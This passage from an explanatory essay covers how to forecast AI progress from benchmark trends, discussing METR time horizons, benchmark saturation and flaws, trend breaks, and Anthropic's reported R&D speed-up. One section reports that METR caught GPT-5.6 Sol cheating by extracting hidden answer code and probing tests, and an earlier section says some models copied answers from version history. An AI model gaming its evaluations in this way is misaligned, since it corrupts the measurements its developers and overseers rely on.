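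That estimate allowed for errors in up to 10% of the problems, but the later revision corrected or removed 43%. Many of the problems that seemed too hard may have been impossible to get right because the answer key was wrong. Epoch AI's estimate also covered only the models of the time. A forecaster who took 70% as a lasting limit would have been wrong within eight months, since Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the corrected Tiers 1–3 in June 2026.

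The revision also affects how to score an old forecast. Epoch AI had projected a score of 70% on Tiers 1–3 in the first half of 2026. GPT-5.4 Pro reached that score on the corrected version but fell 20 points short on the old one. A forecast should state which version of the benchmark counts and what happens if the benchmark's makers correct it.

Testing conditions can also limit scores. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, in November 2025 it let models use ten times as much text because a growing number were reaching the limit before they could finish.

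Faulty tasks can raise a benchmark score as well as lower it. OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark on which the top score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that one review found 27.4% of the 731 public tasks flawed and another found 34.1%. One hidden test required two spaces where the instructions asked for one, so a model that followed the instructions would fail. If every flaw had made models fail, none could have scored above 73%. The top score was higher, so some flaws must have made tasks easier, and the audit did find tests so shallow that incomplete solutions passed. Some models had also copied the answer from a project's version history. A forecaster therefore can't correct such a score by dividing it by the share of sound tasks.

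### How running out of hard tasks can exaggerate progress

When a test runs out of hard tasks, the result looks like a slowdown on a graph of scores but can look like a sudden leap on a graph of time horizons. For example, in a hypothetical test of 20 eight-hour tasks, with β (the steepness of METR's fitted curve) fixed at 0.86, a model that solves 10 tasks has a 50% time horizon of 8 hours, and one that solves 11 has a horizon of 10 hours. Near the top, one more task more than doubles the horizon, from 103 hours with 18 solved to 245 hours with 19, and solving all 20 makes it infinite.

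METR's real estimates are less fragile because they use tasks of many lengths, but they have the same weakness at the top of the range. In a March 2026 note, METR examined how much its results depend on its assumptions, mostly using Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest horizon. Because METR's tasks stop at about 30 hours, they provide little data on where such a strong model's success rate drops below 50%, so the estimate depends heavily on the shape of the curve.

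METR had just corrected one mistake in that shape. Its software used regularization, a penalty on extreme fits, which in this case penalized steep curves and made the fitted curves too shallow. For strong models, a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so their horizons came out too long. Weak models' horizons tended to come out too short. Both errors make a trend line steeper. Removing the penalty on 3 March shortened recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

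Failures on easy tasks have a similar effect. The logistic curve gives a strong model almost no chance of failing a very short task, so a few such failures make the fitted curve shallower. When METR counted Claude Opus 4.6 as succeeding on every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only added successes. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours.

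METR also tried eleven other ways of fitting the results. Reasonable alternatives shortened the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and lengthened their 80% horizons by up to 100%. The method that best predicted results on unseen tasks used the same steepness for every model.

The choice of tasks matters as much as the curve. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and leaving them out changes most models' 50% horizons by 5 to 10%, but it cuts Claude Opus 4.6's by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the difference comes from RE-Bench, a set of five machine learning tasks. On four of them, Claude Opus 4.5's success rates ranged from 0% to 50%, and Claude Opus 4.6's from 86% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorization. METR suspects that the result mainly shows how much a handful of tasks can affect the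 estimate.

Excluding the public tasks also shrinks the apparent doubling in time horizon between GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. If GPT-5.2's horizon of about 6 hours barely changes without those tasks, the gain was only about 20%.

Errors in task lengths bias horizons in the same direction. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' guesses are within a factor of 4. The tasks that appear longest therefore probably include many whose lengths were overestimated, just as the highest scorers on an exam include many who were lucky. To estimate the effect, METR added noise to the lengths, measured how much the horizons grew, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This lowered the estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, though METR could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60%.

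| Change to the analysis | 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None, after the March correction | 12.0 hours |
| All tasks under 15 minutes count as solved | 9 hours |
| Same steepness for every model | about 8.4 hours |
| Adjustment for errors in task lengths | 7.6 hours |
| Private tasks only | 7.2 hours |
| Private tasks only, with the adjustment for errors | 5.3 hours |

Every figure in the table lies within the confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours that Lee reported for this model. That interval spans 3.7 doublings, or 13 months of progress at 3.6 months per doubling. The changes still matter to the trend because they all lower the estimate and mostly affect the newest models. Errors in both directions would largely cancel out over a long trend, but these make the end of the line too high. For example, suppose the horizon appears to double every 3.6 months over a year, but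 the true final figure is 36% lower than the estimate. The true doubling time between the first and last points is then about 4.5 months.

### Above 16 hours

METR added its warning about horizons above 16 hours on 8 May 2026, along with a result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Estimating a 50% horizon requires tasks both shorter and longer than that horizon. For a model with a 16-hour horizon, the only longer tasks are the few between 16 and 30 hours, and researchers guessed most of those lengths.

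The next month, METR (2026) published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol whose result depended mostly on how cheating was treated. METR caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same setup. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code describing the expected answer. On other tasks, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it had to pass.

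| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | not given |

None of these is a sound measurement, and METR doesn't treat any of them as one. Counting cheating as failure understates the model's ability if it could have solved some of the tasks without cheating, and counting it as success gives credit for work the model didn't do. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most.

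A forecaster could use this one evaluation to support almost any claim about the pace of progress. METR had published its result for Claude Opus 4.6 four months earlier, and with a doubling time of 3.6 months the frontier should have risen from 12 hours to about 26. The lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that progress has stopped, and the highest suggests more than four doublings in four months. The expected 26 hours lies inside the confidence intervals of both lower estimates, so the evaluation is not evidence against the trend.

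METR concluded, partly from the long-term trend in AI capabilities, that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models. Using that conclusion to confirm the trend would be circular.

### Five checks

When a curve flattens or leaps, a forecaster can check whether the cause is the test or the models.

| Check | If the test has run out | If progress has slowed |
|---|---|---|
| Count the sound tasks above the best models' level | Few remain | Many remain, and new models keep failing them |
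| Compare 50% and 80% time horizons | The 50% horizon stalls or leaps while the 80% horizon keeps its usual pace | Both slow down |
| Look at unrelated tests | Only nearly solved tests flatten | Tests with plenty of room flatten too |
| Refit without the easiest and hardest tasks | The flattening or leap shrinks | The slowdown remains |
| Move to a harder test that shares some models with the old one | Recent models pull apart again | Recent models stay close together |

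Counting tasks is the easiest check, and adding tasks above the models' level clearly reduces the uncertainty in the estimate. When METR added long tasks in its January revision, the upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. The count should exclude tasks with wrong answer keys and note how many of the long tasks have lengths based on timed human attempts.

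The 80% horizon is useful because it falls at shorter task lengths, where there are more tasks. It is usually between a sixth and a quarter of the 50% horizon, but METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 put it at about 70 minutes, a tenth of the 50% horizon. Such a wide gap suggests that the fitted curve is too shallow and the 50% horizon too long, although impossible tasks can also widen the gap. If the curves for all models are given the same steepness, the ratio returns to about a fifth.

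OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra show why it helps to look at several tests. The newer model, Astra, gained only 1.4 points on GPQA Diamond (94.6% to 96.0%), as one would expect near a ceiling. It improved much more on Terminal-Bench Science (22% to 65%) and AutomationBench (18% to 41%), so there was no general stall. But it also gained only 1.4 points on the coding test DeepSWE (72.7% to 74.1%) and 0.4 points on LifeSciBench (59.9% to 60.3%), though both tests seem to have room left. Either Astra is barely better at that kind of work, or a large share of the remaining tasks are faulty, as on SWE-Bench Pro. Inspecting the failures would help show which.

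For the refit, a forecaster should choose which tasks to leave out by their length or by an audit, not by whether the newest model failed them, because dropping its failures would automatically raise its score. The forecaster could also keep the longest tasks but shorten their assumed lengths. METR tried this by treating every task over 8 hours as an 8-hour task, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10 to 15%. Some horizons stayed above 8 hours, so inflated task lengths could not be the main reason these models had such long horizons.

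Moving to a harder test gives the best evidence, but only if several models take both versions. In METR's January revision, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. Plotting GPT-5 on the old tasks and its successor on the new ones would have added 55% to the apparent progress, equivalent to more than two months of progress at the recent pace. The shared models should include both weak and strong ones, because a single model would not show that the change differs between them.

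A harder test can reveal differences between models that a saturated test no longer shows. On ExploitBench, which asks models to turn known software flaws into working attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% and GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. On a version that OpenAI built from flaws of the previous three months, they scored 5.5% and 39%, which leaves plenty of room to measure later models. The models may have seen the older flaws in training, so the lower scores don't prove that the newer flaws are harder to exploit.

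The new test can also be too hard. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Models have to settle each problem with a computer-checked proof on a budget of $300. GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3%. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none, although they had scored between about 75% and 88% on Tier 4. With repeated attempts and larger budgets, GPT-6 Astra solved five, at a total cost of over $220,000. Four scores of zero and one of 3% aren't enough to establish a slope, so this test can't yet show whether progress in mathematics has slowed.

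## Finding out whether the data contain more than one trend

A trend line can have the wrong slope if the pace of progress changed during the period it covers, even when the scale is suitable and plenty of hard tasks remain. A lasting change in slope is called a regime change if it comes from a change in how progress is made, such as a new way of training models. A single line fitted to data from before and after a regime change has a slope that matches neither period.

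Suppose an index rises 7 points a year for two years and then 14 points a year for one. Its half-yearly values are 0, 3.5, 7, 10.5, 14, 21 and 28. The best straight line through them rises 9 points a year, although the index never rose at that pace. The fit looks excellent (R² = 0.97), so a good fit doesn't prove that there was only one trend. If the new pace continues, the index will reach 42 one year after the last value, while the line will take 22 months to get there.

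An easy first check is to refit the line with later starting dates. METR's doubling time falls by more than half when the line starts in 2024 instead of 2019, which either a break or a gradual acceleration would produce. The scale can also bend a line, as in the flat stretch Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes. A break is therefore more convincing if it also appears on a measure that doesn't use human working time, such as the ECI.

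### Steady trends that bend when combined

A total can accelerate even though none of its parts does. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* charts the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini. The total looks like a straight line on a logarithmic axis, but it grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total rose, the total's growth rate moved toward Anthropic's.

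Something similar can happen to frontier models, because the frontier follows whichever developer's line is highest. If every developer's line is straight, the frontier can only bend upward. Suppose company A gains 10 points a year, and company B starts 10 points behind but gains 15. B takes the lead after two years, and the frontier's slope rises from 10 to 15. The new slope is a sound basis for a forecast, but the bend is no reason to expect another one, because neither company's research has sped up. Drawing each developer's line separately shows whether a bend comes from a change of leader or from a developer speeding up.

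### A procedure for finding breaks

A forecaster who looks at the graph first will tend to choose a curve that happens to fit it, so it is better to list the candidate curves beforehand, including a straight line, a line with a break and at least one curve that slows down. The list should also limit the number of breaks. Three breaks would split twelve frontier models among four lines, with only three models per line, and three points will lie close to some line by luck.

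Curves with more adjustable numbers always fit past data at least as well, so they need a handicap. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) adds together a curve's misses and a penalty for each adjustable number, and the curve with the lowest total wins. For an ordinary least-squares fit it is

BIC = n ln(RSS/n) + k ln n

where n is the number of data points, RSS the sum of the squared misses and k the number of adjustable numbers. A break adds two of these, its date and the new slope. The line with a break therefore wins only if it reduces RSS by more than 1 − n^(−2/n), which is 37% for 10 models, 26% for 20 and 17% for 40.

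BIC is still calculated from the same data used to fit the curve. A back-test on an expanding window is closer to real forecasting. The forecaster fits each curve to the scores of the first few models, predicts the scores of later ones, then adds one more model to the fit and repeats. Curves that fit noise in the earlier scores usually predict the later ones badly.

The last step is to repeat the earlier ones under different rules for which models to include. If leaving out minor releases makes a break in the trend disappear, the break may reflect how often companies release models more than how fast the models improve.

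### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, follows most of this procedure. It covers four measures. Two are the ECI, extended back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022, and the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon. Epoch AI built the third from several mathematics benchmarks, including FrontierMath, with a method much like the ECI's. The fourth comes from WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine learning problems. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each:

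| Curve | Formula for the measure at time t | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | Can jump and change once |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two with a break, as BIC decides | Can change once |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
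| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Keeps rising |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at t₀ |

Reasoning models are those that write out their working before they answer. OpenAI released the first well-known one in September 2024.

The back-tests started with at least four or five data points and measured the root-mean-square error over several periods. Epoch AI had decided in advance to rely mainly on errors within six months of the last data point used. It also prepared the data in four ways. One kept only models that beat every earlier model, and another kept the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two turned the record into daily values, so that a burst of releases would not look like faster progress. The main conclusions held for all four.

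On three of the four measures, fitting separate trend lines to reasoning models and other models predicted best. Reasoning models started from a higher level than the others and improved two to three times as fast. On the fourth measure, WeirdML, a single line for all models predicted best.

Epoch AI tested the ranking by removing one data point at a time, or a tenth of the daily values, and checking whether another curve took first place. On individual measures, several accelerating curves did about as well as the reasoning split, so Epoch AI doesn't claim to know the exact growth rate. This uncertainty matters much more for long forecasts than for short ones. An index that now rises 14 points a year gains 7 points in six months if its pace stays constant, and 7.4 if its pace increases by 3.5 points a year every year. After two years the gains are 28 and 35. Testing six-month errors can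 therefore show that progress has sped up, but it can hardly show whether the speed-up has ended or is still going on.

The reasoning split also relied on hindsight. The back-test on the ECI begins in June 2024, when there were no reasoning models to fit a second line to. A forecaster at the time could not have used the winning curve, and even after the first reasoning model came out, they would have needed several more to estimate the slope. The result is a good reason for anyone forecasting from today's data to start the line in late 2024, but it is weaker evidence that forecasters can spot the next break early.

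Epoch AI acknowledges that the label "reasoning" covers several changes made within a few months of one another, including greater use of reinforcement learning and more computation per answer. The three measures that accelerated consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, and other abilities may have accelerated less. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on. But WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the test for a break in its trend could easily have missed one.

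The study also provides only limited evidence against a slowdown. Epoch AI was looking for acceleration and constrained the smooth curves so that none could flatten, which excluded the S-curve that someone expecting a slowdown would propose. Only the reasoning split and the piecewise line could have shown a fall in pace.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The latest claim of a break concerns one company, Anthropic. METR staff spent eleven weeks there, from August to October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, uses the AECI, which is Anthropic's version of the ECI and includes benchmarks that aren't public.

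According to the passages quoted by the blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The slope is now about 29 points a year, up from about 15. On this measure, Anthropic made as much progress in the past year as in the previous two. Drawing on other evidence as well, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

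The result depends on which models are included. The documentation for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 had given 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's explanation that adding newer, unreleased models raised the figure to 1.9. If a forecaster dates unreleased models by the end of training but older models by their release, the recent line will be too steep.

When METR included models from every developer, the ratio fell to 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's two possible explanations are that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress, or that its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. Either way, the 1.9 ratio compares Anthropic with its own past and doesn't apply to the industry as a whole.

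The ratio also depends on the old slope, and METR warns that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If Anthropic's normal pace was really 20 points a year, for instance, 29 points is an increase of only 45%. The AECI doesn't cover much work that is hard to check, and the speed-up may be smaller there. The ratio could also be too low. Rodriguez, in *AI is now building AI twice as fast*, reports METR's observation that mathematics scores haven't accelerated much, even though AI has begun solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

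### The dispute over the cause

METR says it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It guesses that Anthropic's own use of AI in research accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, although other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI's help Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before.

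There is little public evidence for the 80%. The Indian Express reports that in informal polls, employees using Anthropic's best internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR gave these answers very little weight, because people had put little effort into them and one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company equally. The discount has to be large enough to reduce a factor of 12 for individuals to a factor of 2 for the models.

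The stronger evidence is mostly secret. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't public, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check, but says they prevented other companies from learning how to go faster. McCandlish also agrees that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research but finds it hard to say by how much. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that even METR's own team had some disagreements. Outsiders can therefore examine the change of slope but have to take the explanation for it largely on trust.

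One rival explanation is a one-time jump, which can easily look like a steeper slope. Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, came from a much larger training run than Anthropic's earlier models, and larger models tend to bring a one-time gain. Rodriguez reports the philosopher Toby Ord's argument that, with an allowance for this gain, the slope since then is only about 1.4 times the old one. Suppose an index used to rise 15 points a year and now rises 21, but also jumped 6 points in the middle of the past year. A line fitted to many evenly spaced models from that year would rise 30 points a year, twice the old slope, although the underlying pace is only 1.4 times the old one. Extending that line would overstate the next year's rise by 9 points.

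On LessWrong, *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's graph under several such assumptions. A jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fit the points well, as did a version in which the slope became 1.69 times the old one ten weeks later. Counting only Anthropic's Opus models gave a recent slope of 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the larger Mythos models. Those two slopes can't both last, because the Opus models would soon overtake the Mythos models.

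| Analysis | New slope ÷ old slope |
|---|---|
| METR, Anthropic's models including unreleased ones | 1.9 |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, without the newest models | 1.7 |
| METR, models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR, range over other choices of method and data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Ord, after a jump at Mythos | 1.4 |
| dprkay, after a jump at Mythos | 1.63 |
| dprkay, with the slope changing ten weeks later | 1.69 |

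All the ratios are above 1, so some acceleration is likely, but a forecaster who simply adopts 1.9 ignores several reasonable lower estimates. Rodriguez also relays a reply from the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who said that METR did not rely mainly on the test scores and that they were just the part Anthropic allowed it to publish.

Anthropic's account of Mythos suggests that human research produced at least part of the gain. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Zvi quotes the company as saying that it could confidently attribute the gains it had identified to human research, done without significant help from the AI models of the time. That fits METR's view that AI's share was smaller at first and has grown since, but the start of the speed-up is therefore poor evidence that AI is improving itself.

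The LessWrong writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, proposes a simpler history in which each company's trend broke once. The slope of the ECI frontier roughly doubled in 2024, but only because OpenAI's models began improving faster, while Anthropic's did not. Anthropic's slope roughly doubled in late 2025, which is visible even in the public ECI. Because these breaks happened at separate companies, the frontier's slope did not double twice to four times its old value. Both breaks could have come from training reasoning models on a large scale, which would have produced gains later at Anthropic. But Anthropic released a model with a reasoning mode in February 2025, eight months before its break, so this explanation works only if the large gains came from a later expansion of that training.

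Growth in the number of researchers, or in other research inputs, might also have steepened the line. According to dprkay, two of the 11 Anthropic researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned hiring, and one of them called it the biggest factor.

These explanations lead to different forecasts for the coming year:

| Cause of the speed-up | What should happen next |
|---|---|
| AI is accelerating research | The slope keeps rising as models improve, and other heavy users of AI speed up too |
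| One larger model brought a jump | The slope settles below 1.9 times the old one until the next jump |
| Reasoning training paid off late | The slope stays at its new level |
| Anthropic was catching up | The slope falls toward the rest of the industry's |
| Inputs such as staff grew faster | The slope follows the inputs, and slows when they do |

METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it isn't confident, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. A no-slowdown forecast assumes only that the present slope continues. Expecting the slope to keep increasing is a larger claim, and it depends on what is causing the increase.

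### Few points and convenient dates

If the trend changed recently, there are few results from after the change, so the new slope is uncertain. If five models are spread evenly over a year and each score is typically off by 2 points, the 95% confidence interval for their slope extends about 5 points a year in either direction. If they are spread over six months, it extends about 10. Suppose the old slope is 15 points a year and the new one is measured at 29. Even if the old slope is known exactly, the new one could be anywhere from 1.6 to 2.3 times as steep with a year of data, and from 1.3 to 2.6 times as steep with six months.

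Models that share most of their training add less information to a trend line than the same number of separately trained models would. Two of the unreleased versions on METR's graph have the same dates as public models and score within 1.7 points of them. Dprkay takes each pair to be versions of one underlying model. If that is right, the recent line is based on fewer independent results than it has points.

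Choosing the date of the break after seeing the graph makes it more likely that a forecaster will mistake luck for a real break. If a forecaster tries six dates, and each has a 5% chance of producing a convincing break by luck, the chance that at least one does can be as high as 30%. An interval calculated as if the date had been fixed in advance doesn't account for this. For the Anthropic data, the range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different analyses is therefore a safer guide than the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 around one of them.

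A change in slope is more credible if something outside the benchmark data explains its date. Rodriguez points out that Claude became able to write code on its own for hours at about the time Anthropic's slope changed. But AI companies announce something important almost every month, so a forecaster could find a plausible event near almost any bend. Fixing the date and both slopes now, then checking which line fits later models better, would be more convincing.

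The uncertainty matters in practice because Anthropic had promised certain safety measures for when AI sped up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In August the company said it had not reached that point, but in a later filing for its stock market listing, it said that it had. According to Rodriguez, METR's analysis of the company's private data gave a ratio of 1.97. METR's confidence interval is too wide to show whether the true value is above or below 2.

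### The population forecast for November 2026

The hyperbola in Epoch AI's list has a famous precedent. In November 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published a paper in *Science* that fitted a similar curve to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. They reasoned that people who can communicate cooperate, so a larger population might overcome hardship better and grow faster. In the form of their equation,

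dN/dt = aN^(1 + 1/k), which gives N = K/(t₀ − t)^k

N is the population, and a, k and K are constants. The fitted k was very close to 1, so each doubling takes about half the time that remains before t₀. The population becomes infinite at t₀, and the best estimate of that date was Friday, 13 November 2026.

The date has now passed, and a little over 8 billion people are alive. *Time* reported in 1960 that von Foerster did not really believe the population would become infinite and was using the equation to get attention. In 1962, after critical letters to *Science*, the three authors published a reply whose title, as listed by Umpleby, contrasts "projections" with "forecasts". The curve is still a useful test of what a good fit can establish.

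The fit was very good by the usual standards, with a typical error of about 7% over nearly two thousand years. According to a rough back-test in the paper, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. A modern forecaster running an expanding-window test would have found that the curve's predictions improved with every century of data.

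Population growth began to slow in the 1960s, according to the summary of Alexander (2019) in *1960*, but the slowdown did not show in the total for decades. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026*, observes that the population was still ahead of the curve in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. The curve required growth of 1.5% a year in 1960, 2% by 1977 and 3% by 1994. Actual growth peaked at a little over 2% in the 1960s, well above the rate required then, which gave the population a lead that took decades to disappear. By 1994 growth had fallen to about 1.5%, half the required rate. In *End of the world in 2026?*, the population visibly departs from the curve only around 2000.

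A careful reader could have seen from the data available in 1960 that the date was uncertain. The authors gave a margin of about five and a half years, but that margin assumed the equation was right. *End of the world in 2026?* points out that a curve with k = 1.17 and an infinite population around 2100 also fits reasonably well. The reader could also have known that the curve had to fail before 2026, however well it had fit until then, because no population can be infinite.

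The world totals could not have shown when the trend would fail, because they contained no earlier slowdown of the same kind. Figures for separate countries were more useful. Birth rates had already fallen a long way in much of Europe, but faster growth elsewhere hid this change in the world total. Someone who tracked the growth rate after 1960 could have seen the break by about 1980, about twenty years before it showed in the size of the population.

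## Allowing for noise and for a slowdown with no known cause

A forecast can miss even if the trend holds, because progress is uneven. A company may release two strong models in one spring and nothing better for the rest of the year. The forecaster has to judge how far the measure could be from the line on the target date, and a close fit to past results is little help in judging that.

R², the usual measure of fit, is the share of the variation in the data that the line accounts for. On a steep trend, most of the variation is the rise itself, so R² is high almost automatically. If a time horizon has doubled every seven months for six years, and the yearly values typically lie half a doubling off the line, R² is 0.98. If the trend had lasted twelve years with misses of the same size, R² would be 0.99, although the line would be no closer to the data.

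### Why errors add up

How far a forecast is likely to miss depends on whether later results return to the trend line after a surprise. If a model scores above the line by luck, the next one may fall back to it. But if a new technique produced the high score, later models will build on that technique, and the trend will continue from a higher level.

An ordinary regression line treats every surprise as temporary. A random walk with drift treats every surprise as permanent:

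next year's y = this year's y + μ + a random shock

Here y is the logarithm of the measure, μ is the average yearly rise in y, and the shocks have standard deviation σ. After a shock, y does not tend to return to the old line, so the forecaster starts from the latest value and adds μ for each year ahead.

After τ years, the forecast error has two sources. The τ shocks add up, which contributes a variance of τσ². The forecaster has also estimated μ from only n yearly changes, so the estimate has a variance of σ²/n. An error in μ repeats every year, which multiplies its variance by τ². The total is

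forecast variance = σ²(τ + τ²/n)

For example, if six yearly changes have a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings, the variance two years ahead is 0.25 × (2 + 4/6), or 0.67, and the standard deviation is 0.82 doublings. An 80% range extends 1.28 standard deviations either way, which is 1.05 doublings, or a factor of about 2. Five years ahead, the range extends 1.94 doublings either way, or a factor of 3.8, so a forecast of 100 hours would have an 80% range of about 26 to 380 hours.

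A range that wide can still be useful when the trend is fast. At 1.7 doublings a year, 1.94 doublings takes about 14 months, which would be the margin on the forecaster's date.

### Farmer and Lafond's test on 53 technologies

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested this formula on the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, DNA sequencing and Japanese beer. They back-tested it from every possible date, estimating μ and σ from the five yearly changes before each date, and produced 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead.

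The errors grew with the forecast period much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Good and bad years tended to come in runs, so the shocks canceled out less often than independent shocks would. When Farmer and Lafond allowed for this correlation, the predicted errors matched the real ones well for almost every forecast period. They also used Student's t distribution instead of the normal one, because a σ estimated from only a few changes is uncertain.

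Both corrections matter in the illustration with six yearly changes:

| What the 80% range allows for | Two years ahead | Five years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary surprises only | factor of 1.6 | factor of 1.8 |
| Permanent shocks, with σ known | 2.1 | 3.8 |
| The same, with σ estimated from the six changes | 2.3 | 4.7 |
| The same, with runs of good and bad years | 2.7 | 7.3 |

The last row is approximate, because the formula for correlated shocks is less accurate with so few years of data. Even so, a range taken from an ordinary regression could easily be far too narrow. Farmer and Lafond cite earlier studies that found the same problem with ranges based on how closely a line fits past data.

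Their forecast errors also shrank as they used more history, from 4 yearly changes up to 16, roughly as expected if the underlying process had stayed the same. This counts against restarting the trend line at every apparent break. A line that starts in late 2024 rests on only about two yearly changes, and with σ still at 0.5, the simple formula gives a factor of 6.4 after five years instead of 3.8. If the break is real, the shorter line is still better, but its forecast needs a wider range.

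The value of σ may also be too low. Among the 53 technologies, those that improved faster also varied more, with a yearly σ of roughly three quarters of the yearly improvement. If a time horizon that doubles 1.7 times a year followed the same pattern, its σ would be about 1.3 doublings. None of the 53 improved that fast on average, so this is an extrapolation. But someone who has estimated σ from a few smooth years should at least check whether the conclusion holds with a larger value.

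Farmer and Lafond did not model breaks separately, but their data contained several, which added to the errors they measured. In forecasts many years ahead, progress was slightly slower than predicted, though up to 11 years ahead the difference was small enough to be chance. This is good evidence that technological trends usually continue. However, Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of their original 66 technologies because they showed no significant improvement over their whole record, including nuclear power, which became more expensive. A forecaster at the time could not have known which ones to drop, so the test probably makes trends look somewhat more reliable than they are.

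A second extrapolation of the same progress is less reassuring than it seems. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on time with forecasts based on Wright's law, by which costs fall by a fixed percentage whenever total production doubles. The two kinds of forecast usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts. Forecasts based on the time horizon and the ECI may well do the same, since the two measures largely track the same models.

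### Trends that bent

All these ranges assume that the future will vary about as much as the past did, but some trends have bent much more sharply than that.

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* covers official records from 1903 to 1976. The record rose by an average of 16 mph a year until 1956, then by 129 mph a year until 1965. A forecaster who extended the old slope over those last nine years would have expected a rise of about 140 mph, but the actual rise was nearly 1,200 mph. Extending the new slope after 1965 would have produced forecasts that were too high, because the record has not risen since it reached about 2,200 mph in 1976. At 129 mph a year, it would have risen by more than 6,000 mph since then.

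In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that experts could have foreseen this limit. He says an engineer could have worked out the top speed of the last type of engine, and an economist could have predicted that no country would pay to develop a better one. The engineering claim is plausible, but the economic prediction is easier to make now than it would have been in 1965, when governments had been paying for ever faster aircraft for decades.

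Processor clock speeds rose from about 5 megahertz in the late 1970s to more than 3,000 in the early 2000s, then almost stopped rising. Engineers knew beforehand what would cause the slowdown. They had kept chips from overheating by lowering the voltage each time they shrank the transistors, and leaking current would eventually prevent this. They were less sure when that would happen. Intel was still developing a faster successor to its Pentium 4 until it canceled the design in 2004. Computing power still kept growing, because manufacturers put several processors on each chip. A forecast that assumed no slowdown would therefore have failed badly for clock speed while doing well for calculations per second.

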